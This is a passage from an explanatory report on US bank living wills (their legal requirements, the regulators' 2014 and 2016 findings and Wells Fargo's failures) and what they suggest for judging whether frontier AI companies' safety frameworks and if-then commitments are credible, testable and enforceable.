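# Lessons from bank living wills for credible frontier AI safety plans and commitments

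## What a bank living will and a lab safety framework each promise

A living will, or resolution plan, is a bank's written plan for how it could fail and be sold or wound down without a public rescue or wide disruption. Large banks in the United States have had to file these plans since 2012. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will detect and manage severe risks from its most advanced models. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. The legal settings differ, but in both documents a company writes down in advance what it will do in an emergency. Regulators have reviewed the bank plans for more than a decade, so they are a natural comparison for the newer AI frameworks.

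### Why banks plan for their own failure

A large bank owes money to thousands of other institutions and is owed money by thousands more. If it fails suddenly, its creditors lose money or lose access to it, and lenders stop lending to any firm that might be next. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, owing well over $600 billion, after US authorities failed to find a buyer and declined to bail it out (Montet 2018). A money market fund, which investors treat almost as cash, held $785 million of Lehman's debt; its shares fell below their standard value of $1 and its assets shrank by $27.3 billion in two days, according to the fund tracker Crane Data. Credit became scarce in the United States and Europe, and, according to the economics site Money and Banking, the American economy shrank faster that autumn than in any earlier quarter on record.

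Some of this damage came from how Lehman failed. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014) describes a bankruptcy that involved 209 registered subsidiaries and led to insolvency proceedings in more than eighty jurisdictions. In a longer study, Fleming and Sarkar concluded that Lehman's poor planning before bankruptcy may have substantially reduced what was left for creditors, and that a more orderly process could have spared investors some of their losses. No rule had required Lehman to prepare. This left officials to choose between letting an unprepared firm go through bankruptcy and supporting it with public money, according to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*.

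Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills*, one of the act's chief aims was financial stability without emergency government help for troubled firms. If a giant bank could go bankrupt without wrecking the economy, officials would have a third option. The bankruptcy would have to be planned in advance, and the act required the bank to do the planning.

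### What section 165(d) requires

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the parent company of a large banking group to file a living will, here called the 165(d) plan. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review it jointly. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the parent companies of banks, while the FDIC insures deposits and takes over insured banks when they fail. Their joint rule, *Resolution Plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the most systemically important US banking groups, other US and foreign banking groups with $250 billion or more in assets, and any other financial company the government has designated for Federal Reserve supervision. In 2016 the asset threshold was still $50 billion.

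The largest US banking groups file living wills every two years and the rest file every three, some in a much reduced form. The Federal Reserve (2025) released the public parts of plans due in July 2025 from eight American and 56 foreign organisations. Fifteen more had to file by October 1, according to a second Federal Reserve notice (2025).

The plan has to show a "rapid and orderly resolution". Under the rule, this means a reorganisation or liquidation under the US Bankruptcy Code, within a reasonable time, that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to the country's financial stability. The company must allow for the possibility that it fails during a severe economic downturn, using a scenario that the Federal Reserve supplies, and may not count on extraordinary support from any government to prevent its failure.

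A full plan contains a description of the company and a strategy for taking it apart. In the description, the company identifies its main businesses, the subsidiaries that matter to them, and its "critical operations", meaning those whose interruption would threaten US financial stability. It lists who owns each important subsidiary, where it has pledged collateral and to whom, which counterparties it depends on, and which payment and clearing systems it uses. It also has to trace what its subsidiaries share, such as staff, software, funding and guarantees, because a buyer who takes over one subsidiary may find that a bankrupt sister company owns the software that subsidiary runs on.

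For the strategy, the company sets out the actions it would take, how long each would need, and how much cash and capital each important subsidiary would require during the process. It must name the obstacles and give a timetable for removing them. It must also describe any exercise it has run to test the plan, and analyse whether its information systems could deliver the necessary data in time. This last requirement concerns operational readiness, which is what a firm can do when it needs its plan, such as produce data or move money, as opposed to what it has written down. The Federal Reserve can use its examination powers to check this readiness.

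All the largest US banking groups have chosen the same basic design, which the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024) calls a single point of entry. Only the parent company goes into bankruptcy, while its important operating subsidiaries, including the bank that holds deposits, stay open. The parent's shareholders and creditors therefore take the losses, and customers can keep using their accounts if all goes well. The design depends on the subsidiaries having enough money to keep operating when outsiders are reluctant to lend to them.

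The company's board of directors must approve the plan before it goes to the agencies. The company splits it into a public section, which summarises certain elements, and a confidential one, and must give the agencies whatever information and access to staff they jointly decide they need. The plan does not bind a bankruptcy court, and the rule gives private parties no right to sue over it. Its value lies in the preparation it requires of the firm and in what the regulators can do with their findings.

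The Code of Federal Regulations defines two grades of these findings in *Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans*. A deficiency is a weakness that the two agencies jointly judge could undermine the plan's feasibility. It accompanies a joint decision that the plan is "not credible" or would not facilitate an orderly resolution in bankruptcy. The company then normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan, and may face penalties if the revision fails. A shortcoming is a weakness or gap that raises questions about feasibility but that the agencies do not jointly judge to be a deficiency. It has no immediate legal consequence, but if the company has not dealt with it by the next plan, the agencies may find a deficiency in that plan.

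A flaw counts as a deficiency only if both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve consider it fatal. The agencies report their conclusions to the company in a published feedback letter, which can also set expectations for the next plan. They ordinarily have twelve months to send it. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) announced the replies to the October 2025 plans on September 29, 2026, two days before the deadline.

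### The separate plan for the insured bank

The FDIC requires a second document, here called the insured-bank plan, and the two are easy to confuse because the same banking group may file both. They differ because American law treats a failed bank differently from its parent company. The parent can enter ordinary bankruptcy, but the insured bank cannot. Instead, the FDIC takes control of the bank under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and may sell it over a weekend or run it through a temporary "bridge bank" while looking for buyers. With limited exceptions, the FDIC must choose the method that costs its insurance fund least.

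In a 165(d) plan, the company explains how the whole group could be resolved by its own efforts, without public support. In an insured-bank plan, it gives the FDIC the information and analysis the agency would need to resolve the bank itself. The scenarios can contradict each other, because the insured bank never fails under a single point of entry, while the insured-bank plan covers its failure. The FDIC wants both plans so that it is ready if the group's preferred strategy does not work.

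Congress wrote the 165(d) requirement into statute, while the insured-bank plan rests on a rule that the FDIC adopted in 2012 and revised in 2024. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, objected in January 2026 that no statute explicitly requires the insured-bank plans, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Gould suggests easing bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The current rule requires full plans from insured banks with at least $100 billion in assets and shorter filings from those with $50 billion to $100 billion. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to remove more than half of the required content and to stop assessing whether the plans are credible, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).

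### What an AI company promises

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, often called labs, test those models for dangerous abilities. A lab's safety framework sets out what it tests for and what it will do about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, covers twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

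Most frameworks centre on conditional commitments, also called if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if X happens, we will do Y". For example, a company might promise to strengthen security and limit deployment if one of its models can help a novice make a biological weapon. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. The "then" half has two parts because people could steal the model or misuse it through ordinary access. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. Deployment limits govern ordinary use, and the company may restrict who has access or train the model to refuse certain requests.

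OpenAI's commitments depend heavily on how its thresholds are worded. A model reaches the "High" biological threshold if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices produce a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts people with only basic technical training in a relevant field as novices. "Counterfactual" means that only help beyond what the person could have managed with the tools available in 2021 counts. For a model that reaches this threshold, OpenAI requires suitable security controls during development and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers, among other things, helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, safeguards must be in place during development whether or not the company plans to release the model.

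A company therefore needs a way to decide whether X has happened. Bank regulators would recognise the condition as a trigger if it is measurable, fixed in advance, and obliges someone to act. "Meaningful" assistance is harder to measure than a bank's cash balance, and tests do not always give a yes or a no. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

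Not every framework has all of these parts. All twelve frameworks in the METR survey include measures to limit misuse after deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Bengio and colleagues write that most of this risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

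### Three questions for both kinds of plan

Living wills and safety frameworks share three features that make them hard to take at face value. First, the firm that the promises are meant to bind also writes them, so it chooses much of the wording and knows the weak points better than any reader. Second, the firm writes the promises before the event they concern has happened. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, said in 2016 that it was uncertain whether the largest companies' living wills would work, in part because none of the companies had used its plan to go through bankruptcy. Third, keeping the promises is expensive when the firm has to act on them. A bank's owners stand to lose their investment in an orderly bankruptcy and would do better in a rescue. An AI company that reaches a threshold may have to hold back its best product while competitors sell theirs.

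One difference is that a living will deals with the aftermath of a failure, while a safety framework is supposed to prevent the harm. But they have enough in common to justify asking the same things of both.

The first is whether a plan is credible, which here means both likely to work under realistic conditions and likely to be carried out by the firm that wrote it. A bank might have a sound bankruptcy strategy that its directors would put off using until the cash had run out, and an AI company might sincerely apply safeguards that a determined attacker can get around. The bank rule uses "credible" as a legal standard but doesn't include the word in its list of definitions. The agencies clarify its meaning through the deficiencies they find in plans.

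A plan is testable if an outsider can check it before the event it is meant for. An examiner can ask a bank to list its pledged collateral by the next morning and see whether it does. Similarly, an AI company might let an independent group run the dangerous-capability tests itself or try to defeat the safeguards.

Finally, a plan is enforceable if someone other than its author can penalize the firm when the plan is inadequate or the firm ignores it. The penalty could be a legal sanction, a lost contract, or a blocked product. A testable plan is not necessarily enforceable. For example, a company could publish a threshold that any competent laboratory can check, then openly cross it without penalty.

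## The first living wills and why regulators faulted them, 2010–2014

Living wills for banks were a new idea when Congress adopted them. On June 17, 2009, Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, told London bankers that making a will should be part of good housekeeping for banks. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, tentatively traces the name to that speech. On the same day, the Obama administration published a financial reform plan that would require large firms to write "Rapid Resolution Plans". Suska (2017), in *Reappraising Dodd-Frank’s Living Will Regime*, found little in the proposal about what these should contain. The administration hoped that planning would push firms to simplify their organisation and leave officials and creditors better prepared if a firm collapsed. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act thirteen months later.

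The act also narrowed the alternatives to bankruptcy, so much depended on whether the banks' own plans would work. The Federal Reserve could no longer design an emergency loan for one troubled firm, as it had in 2008, and needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for any wider lending programme. As a fallback, the FDIC gained the power to take over a failing financial group and fund it temporarily with public money. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary must agree to use that power, according to Zhang.

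### The 2011 rule and its undefined standard

If the two agencies jointly reject a plan and the firm fails to fix it, they can require the firm to hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth. If the firm still has no acceptable plan two years later, they can order it to sell parts of its business. Suska thought it noteworthy that Congress tied such strong penalties to whether a plan is "credible" without defining the word.

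The Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed a joint rule in April 2011 and summarised the 22 comment letters they received in *Resolution Plans Required* (2011). Several commenters asked how the agencies would decide that a plan was not credible, and some suggested working out the standard over time. One wanted the plans to include practice exercises. Others objected to a proposed requirement that each firm show it could promptly produce the data behind its plan, and wanted supervisors to assess this case by case. Some called the requirement to plan for several economic scenarios unworkable.

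The final rule of November 1, 2011 kept the economic scenarios and left "credible" undefined. In the accompanying text, the agencies told banks that they did not expect to find the first plans deficient and would treat early filings as a foundation for better ones. This was reasonable for an exercise nobody had tried before, but three years later it gave the Federal Reserve a reason not to reject plans it considered unrealistic.

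### The early debate over what a plan could do

Some early hopes for living wills involved pre-commitment, which means limiting one's choices now to guard against later temptation. Governments face such a temptation with large banks. In calm years, officials want investors to believe there will be no rescue, so that investors lend carefully. During a panic, a rescue looks cheaper than a collapse. Investors can foresee this and may lend too freely to a bank they expect the government to save. In *Living Wills and Pre-Commitment*, Feibelman (2011) connected the new plans with pre-commitment and was confident that they could prove to be one of the reform's major innovations.

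However, a living will does little to bind officials, because nothing in it stops them from rescuing the bank by some other legal route. It can make a refusal to rescue more believable only if it makes the bank's failure less damaging, so that officials have less reason to intervene. The pre-commitment argument therefore depends on the plan working.

Other supporters expected firms to benefit from writing the plans. The law professor David Skeel suggested that firms would simplify themselves once they saw how complex they were. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs each had more than 3,000 subsidiaries, according to figures reproduced in Money and Banking's *Living Wills or Phoenix Plans* (2014). Michael Barr, who helped design the Dodd-Frank Act at the Treasury, made a similar case in Knowledge at Wharton's *Peter Conti-Brown and Michael S. Barr on Banks' 'Living Wills'*. He argued that a firm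 that has to plan its own break-up must match its businesses to its legal entities and think about how each could keep operating while the group is wound down.

The sceptics included Nizan Packin, whose 2012 article "The Case Against the Dodd-Frank Act's Living Wills" examined how the requirement worked in practice and its problems. Zhang places Packin among the scholars who questioned whether living wills were credible at all. Adam Levitin had written in 2011 that the plans were unlikely to prevent the biggest firms from failing or to help resolve them. Another critic, David Zaring, wanted the plans treated as a side measure.

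When the first public summaries appeared in 2012, The Nation's *Banks Release Weak Living Wills* reported critics' worry that a firm has no reason to write a clear plan for its own dissolution, since a useless plan makes a bailout more likely. Other critics doubted that anyone could foresee the conditions of the next crisis. The legal scholar Mehrsa Baradaran, in *Regulation by Hypothetical* (2014), objected that such rules base intervention on speculative predictions. Fortune's *Are big banks doomed to fail?* (2011) argued that living wills could not work in a panic like that of 2008–09, when markets essentially closed. It cited Jim Millstein, a former Treasury restructuring officer, who held the same view.

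These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a plan can show regulators which subsidiary runs a bank's payment software and still be useless as a guide to bankruptcy. In 2017, Suska conceded that living wills could not solve the problem of banks too big to fail, but defended the requirement for its smaller benefits, such as better information for regulators and more attention from executives. Those benefits have to justify a considerable expense. JPMorgan said in 2015 that more than a thousand of its employees worked on its plan.

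Before the act passed, Ron Feldman of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis argued in *Forcing Financial Institution Change Through Credible Recovery/Resolution Plans* (2010) that it was "wishful thinking" to expect orderly failures from living wills unless planning changed the firms immediately, supervisors led the work and its outcomes were transparent. Congress left the drafting to the firms. The agencies' reviews of the plans would determine whether the system met Feldman's other two conditions.

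### The filings of 2012 and 2013

The first deadline, July 1, 2012, applied to the five largest American banks and four foreign ones, according to ThinkAdvisor's *‘Living Wills’ Expose Banks’ Fragility, but Won’t Forestall Disaster* (2012). The agencies' first group of filers included eleven banks: seven American (JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon) and four foreign (Deutsche Bank, Barclays, UBS and Credit Suisse).

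The plans soon disappointed officials. In November 2012 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said they had confirmed that regulators were "a long way" from being able to let a large, complex firm go bankrupt without major disruption. He also said the plans had helped regulators better understand the obstacles, the kind of benefit the defenders had predicted.

In April 2013 the agencies issued instructions for the second round, and they moved its deadline from July to October to give firms time to respond, as the Federal Reserve (2013) announced. The FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Guidance for 2013 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions* (2013) identified five obstacles that every plan had to address:

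- Courts in several countries might run competing insolvency proceedings for parts of the same group.
- Foreign authorities might hold on to the assets within their borders, which regulators call ring-fencing.
- Subsidiaries might lose shared services, or their access to payment systems.
- Trading partners might end their contracts all at once.
- Some part of the group might run out of cash.

The agencies also ruled out some convenient assumptions. A bank could assume at most 30 days between the onset of serious trouble and bankruptcy, and could not assume it would get unsecured loans just before it filed. But the agencies let banks assume that only their own firm was in trouble, that markets were functioning and that competitors could take on new business. A bank had to justify assuming that it alone was in trouble in its recession scenarios, and had to consider market conditions at the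 time if it planned to sell assets. The starting point was still a bank that fails alone, whereas Lehman had failed during a wider crisis. The regulators had therefore permitted some of the optimism in the 2013 plans.

### The August 2014 letters

On August 5, 2014 the agencies sent each of the eleven firms a joint letter about its 2013 plan. They did not publish the letters but summarised the common faults in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014). They credited the firms with clearer narratives and attempts to deal with the five obstacles. Their first main criticism was that the plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how others, including customers, trading partners, investors, clearing houses and regulators, would behave. In a separate statement the Federal Reserve (2014) added that firms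 had been too optimistic about escaping the consequences of bankruptcy and had relied on unsupported expectations about how foreign authorities would act.

The agencies' second criticism was that the firms had failed to make, "or even to identify", the structural changes that an orderly bankruptcy would require. The agencies told them to simplify their legal structures, organise the parent company so that it could fail without bringing down the rest of the firm, and secure the services their subsidiaries shared. The firms also had to show operational readiness, for example by producing reliable information quickly.

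They also had to amend their financial contracts. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from cancelling contracts and seizing assets, but the law exempted derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When Lehman failed, it had more than 900,000 derivatives positions, and most of its counterparties rushed to terminate them. Many then disagreed with Lehman about who owed whom. Suska describes one dispute in which Lehman claimed $484 million from a counterparty that claimed $217 million from Lehman. In 2014 the agencies wanted contracts that would make counterparties wait before terminating, and banks needed their counterparties' agreement to make this change.

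The agencies disagreed about the verdict. The FDIC's board found the eleven plans "not credible", while the Federal Reserve Board found that the firms had to take immediate action and show the results in their 2015 plans. Since the law requires a joint finding, the FDIC's vote did not oblige any firm to resubmit, as the FDIC director Jeremiah Norton acknowledged in *Determination Regarding 2013 Resolution Plans of Eleven First Wave Covered Companies* (2014). The vote also moved no firm closer to a penalty. A press report, *Regulators tell banks resubmit living wills* (Huddleston, 2014), wrongly attributed the phrase "not credible" to both agencies.

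The Federal Reserve gave largely procedural reasons for its restraint. It cited the agencies' 2011 assurance that they did not expect to find early plans deficient, and noted that they had not yet jointly told the firms what was wrong with the 2013 plans. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) gave this argument some weight, noting that the firms had filed three rounds of plans, including one in July 2014, before receiving any meaningful company-specific feedback. It suggested that the agencies may have disagreed about whether they could properly reject a plan without first giving the firm such feedback and a chance to respond.

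Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, dismissed this argument. In *Credibility of the 2013 Living Wills Submitted By First Wave Filers*, Hoenig (2014) pointed out that bankruptcy law was itself a form of guidance, and that many of these firms employed teams of experts who planned restructurings for clients. Trade reporting in *FDIC’s Hoenig seen as main threat to banks’ living wills* later named him as the main reason for the FDIC's rejection.

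Hoenig objected mostly to the plans' substance. In his judgement, none gave a clear path through bankruptcy that didn't require unrealistic assumptions and direct or indirect public support. The largest firms had almost $22 of assets for each dollar of capital, compared with about $12 in the rest of the industry. At that ratio, a fall of less than 5 percent in the value of a firm's assets would wipe out its capital, so a failing bank might have little time to prepare.

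Both agencies signed the letters, so they had agreed on a list of faults serious enough to require changes at every firm. They disagreed largely over what to call the result and what should follow from it. Both warned that if the 2015 plans did not respond to the letters, they expected to use their authority to find that those plans failed the law's requirements. But the firms had to show only "significant progress" by then, which Cleary Gottlieb took to mean that they need not have fixed everything.

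### How one assumption can overturn a plan

A plan whose calculations are all correct can still fail if it depends on cooperation or money that disappears in a crisis. For example, an invented banking group has a parent company in New York, several American subsidiaries and one subsidiary in London. After heavy losses, the parent files for bankruptcy on a Sunday night while the subsidiaries stay open. The American subsidiaries hold $35 billion in cash, and the London one holds $25 billion. The bank's planners expect customers and trading partners to withdraw $5 billion a day from the American subsidiaries for ten days and then calm down. They expect the London subsidiary to need $5 billion in total over the same period.

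The plan works on these figures. London keeps the $5 billion it needs and sends the other $20 billion to New York. The American subsidiaries then have $55 billion to cover $50 billion of withdrawals, so they end the ten days with $5 billion left and need no public money.

Now suppose everything else stays the same, but the British regulator orders the London subsidiary to keep all its cash until its own customers are safe. The American subsidiaries have only their original $35 billion, which lasts seven days. To keep paying from the eighth day, they need another $15 billion. They could sell assets in a hurry, but buyers would know they were desperate and offer low prices, which would add to the losses. If they cannot raise the money, the group must either let its subsidiaries fail too or ask for the public support that its plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

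The British regulator in this example has good reason to give the order, because its job is to protect people in Britain. Hoenig expected ring-fencing to be "the norm not the exception" in a crisis. The assumptions in a plan also tend to fail together. News that worries the regulator will probably worry customers too, and if they withdraw $7 billion a day, the cash lasts only five days.

Borrowing is just as uncertain. A bankrupt company normally keeps operating on new loans, called debtor-in-possession financing, whose lenders are promised repayment before older creditors. Hoenig noted that no firm had shown where it would get such a loan as failure approached. Levitin later argued in *Bankruptcy's Lorelei* that a large financial institution could not get this financing from the normal sources, and that poor coordination between countries would also frustrate its bankruptcy.

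A bank can ask foreign regulators for assurances, but neither those nor a more persuasive description of its assumptions can guarantee their help, and Cleary Gottlieb noted that cross-border cooperation depends mainly on governments. The bank can make itself less dependent on that help. If the invented group had kept another $15 billion with its American subsidiaries from the start, it could have met the expected withdrawals even without London's cash. But it would have had to raise that money in good times or take it from profitable uses, a cost its written plan had let it avoid. The agencies later set formulas for how much cash and capital firms should hold in advance.

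### What outsiders could judge

Almost nobody outside the banks and the agencies could have checked the assumptions in a real plan. The confidential versions reportedly ran to tens of thousands of pages. The public versions, which the agencies posted online, were typically 15 to 30 pages long, according to Suska. They described a firm's structure, its risks and its general route through bankruptcy. A reader would also have needed the supporting analysis to judge whether that route was realistic, such as how much cash each subsidiary required and where it would come from.

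*Living wills and cross-border resolution of systemically important banks* (Carmassi and Herring, 2013) compared the plans' public sections with what the law required and found too little in them for market discipline, in which investors charge riskier banks more. Some did not even improve a reader's understanding of the firm. The study covered only a few plans and had support from the Systemic Risk Council, a group that campaigns for financial reform. But Hoenig, who had access to the full plans, also wanted more of them published so that investors could judge whether firms were making progress. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, agreed, arguing that publication would draw on the market's expertise and show that regulators were serious about letting firms fail.

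The agencies promised in August 2014 to look for ways to make future plans more transparent, but they kept that year's letters private. The public knew which faults were common among the eleven firms, but not how serious they were at any one bank. The agencies first published their letters in April 2016, when they also jointly rejected plans for the first time.

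## Five rejections and one penalty, 2015–2017

The eight largest American banking groups filed new living wills in July 2015, after the warnings in the 2014 letters. On April 13, 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they had jointly rejected five of the eight, which put those banks at risk of penalties under the Dodd-Frank Act. Four fixed their plans in time, but Wells Fargo did not, and the agencies restricted its expansion for a little over four months.

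### From a rejected plan to a forced sale

The penalties come in a fixed order. The statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, and the agencies' joint rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) and eCFR's *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan*, lay out these steps:

1. The two agencies agree that a plan is not credible or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy. They notify the company in writing and identify the deficiencies.
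2. The company files a revised plan, normally within 90 days, though the agencies can jointly set a shorter or longer period. It must explain what it has revised, what changes it proposes to its business and structure, and why it believes the plan would now work.
3. If the company misses the deadline, or the agencies jointly find that the revision does not cure the deficiencies, they may impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements. They may instead restrict the growth, activities or operations of the company or any subsidiary.
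4. If the company still has no adequate plan two years after that decision, the agencies may jointly order it to sell assets or operations of their choosing. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal financial regulators, and must judge the sale necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

After a joint finding, the agencies must notify the company and the company must submit a revised plan, but penalties are optional. Either agency can prevent a penalty by declining to find the revised plan inadequate. Once a penalty is in force, it ends only when both agencies agree that the company has fixed its plan, so either agency can prolong it.

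Only regulators can use these powers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No limiting effect or private right of action; confidentiality of resolution plans* (2014) rules out private lawsuits over a living will, even by a creditor who thinks a bank's plan is hopeless. The plan also does not bind a bankruptcy court, or the FDIC if it takes over the failed group. The penalties apply only to inadequate plans, not to a company that files a good plan and then ignores it as it starts to fail.

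### The verdicts of April 2016

The table combines the results in the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) with the faults described in the assessment framework that the Federal Reserve released the same day.

| Bank | Finding | Main faults | Repairs due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Joint rejection | Estimates of the cash its subsidiaries would need; triggers for supporting them and for filing for bankruptcy | October 1, 2016 |
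| Bank of New York Mellon | Joint rejection | Shared services; assumptions about the use of a bridge bank; slow progress in reorganising subsidiaries | October 1, 2016 |
| JPMorgan Chase | Joint rejection | Cash estimates; organisation of subsidiaries and options for selling businesses; plan for shrinking its derivatives and trading; triggers for bankruptcy | October 1, 2016 |
| State Street | Joint rejection | Shared services; organisation of subsidiaries; capital assumptions; cash estimates | October 1, 2016 |
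| Wells Fargo | Joint rejection | Material errors; shared services and the plan to sell the bank by region; organisation of subsidiaries | October 1, 2016 |
| Goldman Sachs | The FDIC alone rejected the plan | Derivatives; method for estimating cash needs after bankruptcy | July 1, 2017 |
| Morgan Stanley | The Federal Reserve alone rejected the plan | Cash available for resolution | July 1, 2017 |
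| Citigroup | Neither agency rejected the plan | Shortcomings, particularly in its triggers | July 1, 2017 |

All the rejected banks except Wells Fargo also had shortcomings to fix by July 2017. The agencies cautioned that how much work a bank had to do depended more on the kind of deficiencies it had than on their number.

The agencies had already raised many of the faults in 2014. Four of the five rejected banks still had not worked out how to organise their subsidiaries for a bankruptcy, and three still had not dealt adequately with shared services. But the banks had made some real changes. All eight had joined an industry agreement that would make counterparties wait before terminating derivatives contracts when a bank failed, as the agencies had asked in 2014.

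The results for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley show how much depends on a joint finding. Only one agency rejected each bank's plan, and it was a different agency each time, so the FDIC was not simply stricter than the Federal Reserve. Because the agencies disagreed, the faults at both banks counted only as shortcomings, and neither bank faced the October deadline. Fauver (2017), in *The Long Journey to “Adequate”*, counts both as having passed, along with Citigroup. That is accurate about the consequences, but only Citigroup was rejected by neither agency. The two grades of fault were easy to confuse, and the agencies had to reissue Morgan Stanley's letter because a drafting error had called one shortcoming a deficiency.

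### Published criteria, and a complaint about unpublished ones

On April 12, 2016, the day before the announcement, the GAO published a critical review of the whole process. It had studied how the agencies handled the plans of 2012 to 2014 and interviewed 25 companies that filed them, as well as 20 bankruptcy lawyers, investors, academics and others. It found that the two agencies had similar review processes and coordinated them, but had never disclosed how they decided whether a plan was credible or which smaller companies could file reduced plans. The agencies regarded this information as confidential. The GAO replied that companies could have used it to improve their plans, and that secrecy could undermine public and market confidence in the plans.

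The GAO also doubted that the annual schedule was workable. The agencies had taken nine months on average to review a plan, and one of them thought a company should ideally have six months to act on the feedback. Those periods add up to fifteen months, and a company could also need up to three months to get a plan approved internally. On a yearly cycle, a bank might have to finish its next plan before it had fully dealt with the criticism of the last one.

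Companies with at least $100 billion in nonbank assets generally told the GAO that planning had brought some operational improvements, while those with less said they had gained little. Both groups worded their answers for a government auditor, and the GAO used its own judgement to pick the companies, so the answers are not a reliable guide to the whole industry.

The Federal Reserve and FDIC accepted the recommendations in a March letter, before the review came out, according to American Banker's *Regulators Agree Living Will Process Is Flawed, Needs Changes*. They required no full plans from the eight banks in 2016, and by December 2017 they were considering a two-year cycle, regreport.info reported in *Four big banks’ ‘living wills’ (out of eight) still need work* (2017). They lengthened the cycle by rule in 2019.

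The agencies immediately increased transparency by releasing the previously confidential feedback letters with limited redactions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016). The Federal Reserve's accompanying framework listed seven main areas of review. A bank needed enough capital and enough cash in the subsidiaries that had to stay open. Its directors needed triggers that would warn them of trouble in time to prepare for bankruptcy. The agencies checked its operational readiness, such as whether it could track collateral and continue making payments. They also looked at how it had organised its subsidiaries, how it would handle its derivatives and trading, and whether it had followed their earlier advice.

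The framework defined deficiencies and shortcomings in much the same terms as today's rule. For the 2015 plans, a lack of demonstrable progress since 2014 could also count as a deficiency. The agencies could therefore reject a bank's plan because the bank had failed to act, even if the plan described the necessary actions well.

Outsiders could use the letters to compare banks for the first time. The agencies described the cash problems at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase in identical words, which suggests that they applied a common standard. But the framework gave no numerical pass mark for the seven areas. In a later review of ten filers, the GAO found that regulators considered the nature of a weakness, its potential effect and how likely that effect was. Much of the evidence also stayed secret, so readers could follow the agencies' reasoning but couldn't check it. In the published letter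 to Wells Fargo, the agencies blacked out the number of regions the bank would be split into and the passages from its plan that they considered too vague.

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, has since argued that the agencies treated the banks unfairly. Gould (2026), in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, complained that the agencies rejected the 2015 plans using expectations they had never stated publicly. At the same time, the agencies issued guidance for the 2017 plans without first inviting public comment, and the banks treated it as binding. Gould, who had helped banks write living wills, thought the banks had good reason to do so, since a bank that failed the test could eventually be broken up. The agencies asked for comments on largely the same guidance in 2018 and finalised it in 2019.

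The first part of this complaint is weaker than it sounds, because regulators had privately told the banks many of the unpublished expectations. In their April 2016 letter to Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) listed the guidance of April 2013, a letter of November 2014 and a clarification of February 2015. In the 2014 letter, the regulators had explicitly warned the bank that they could reject its next plan if it did not make demonstrable progress. The complaint about the guidance is harder to dismiss, because guidance can be legally voluntary and still leave a bank little choice.

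The law firm Cleary Gottlieb thought the new standards might help banks fail in an orderly way under a single point of entry, where only the parent company goes bankrupt. But it argued that if every bank arranged its debt and subsidiaries in the same way, banks could become less flexible and perhaps less resilient in an unforeseen crisis.

### Wells Fargo fails a second time

Many people had thought Wells Fargo would be the easiest big bank to wind down because it concentrated on traditional banking. In November 2014 the agencies had found only shortcomings in its plan. By April 2016 it faced the harshest criticism of the five rejected banks, according to American Banker's *Why Wells Failed Its Second Living Will Test*.

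From October 2016, Wells Fargo was also the only one of the eight banks whose strategy used what regulators call multiple points of entry. Its parent company would go through bankruptcy while the FDIC took over the bank itself and placed it in a temporary bridge bank. Regional pieces of the bank would then go to different buyers. Bank of New York Mellon had also relied on a bridge bank, but it switched to a single point of entry in its October 2016 submission.

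The Federal Reserve and FDIC identified three deficiencies in Wells Fargo's 2015 plan. The first concerned the bank's control over its own planning. The plan's financial information contained material errors, and the bank had to resubmit it. In the original version, the bank's cash holdings and the rate at which they fell did not fit the plan's premise that the bank had failed. The plan described several layers of internal review, but the agencies doubted that these were thorough because nobody had noticed the errors.

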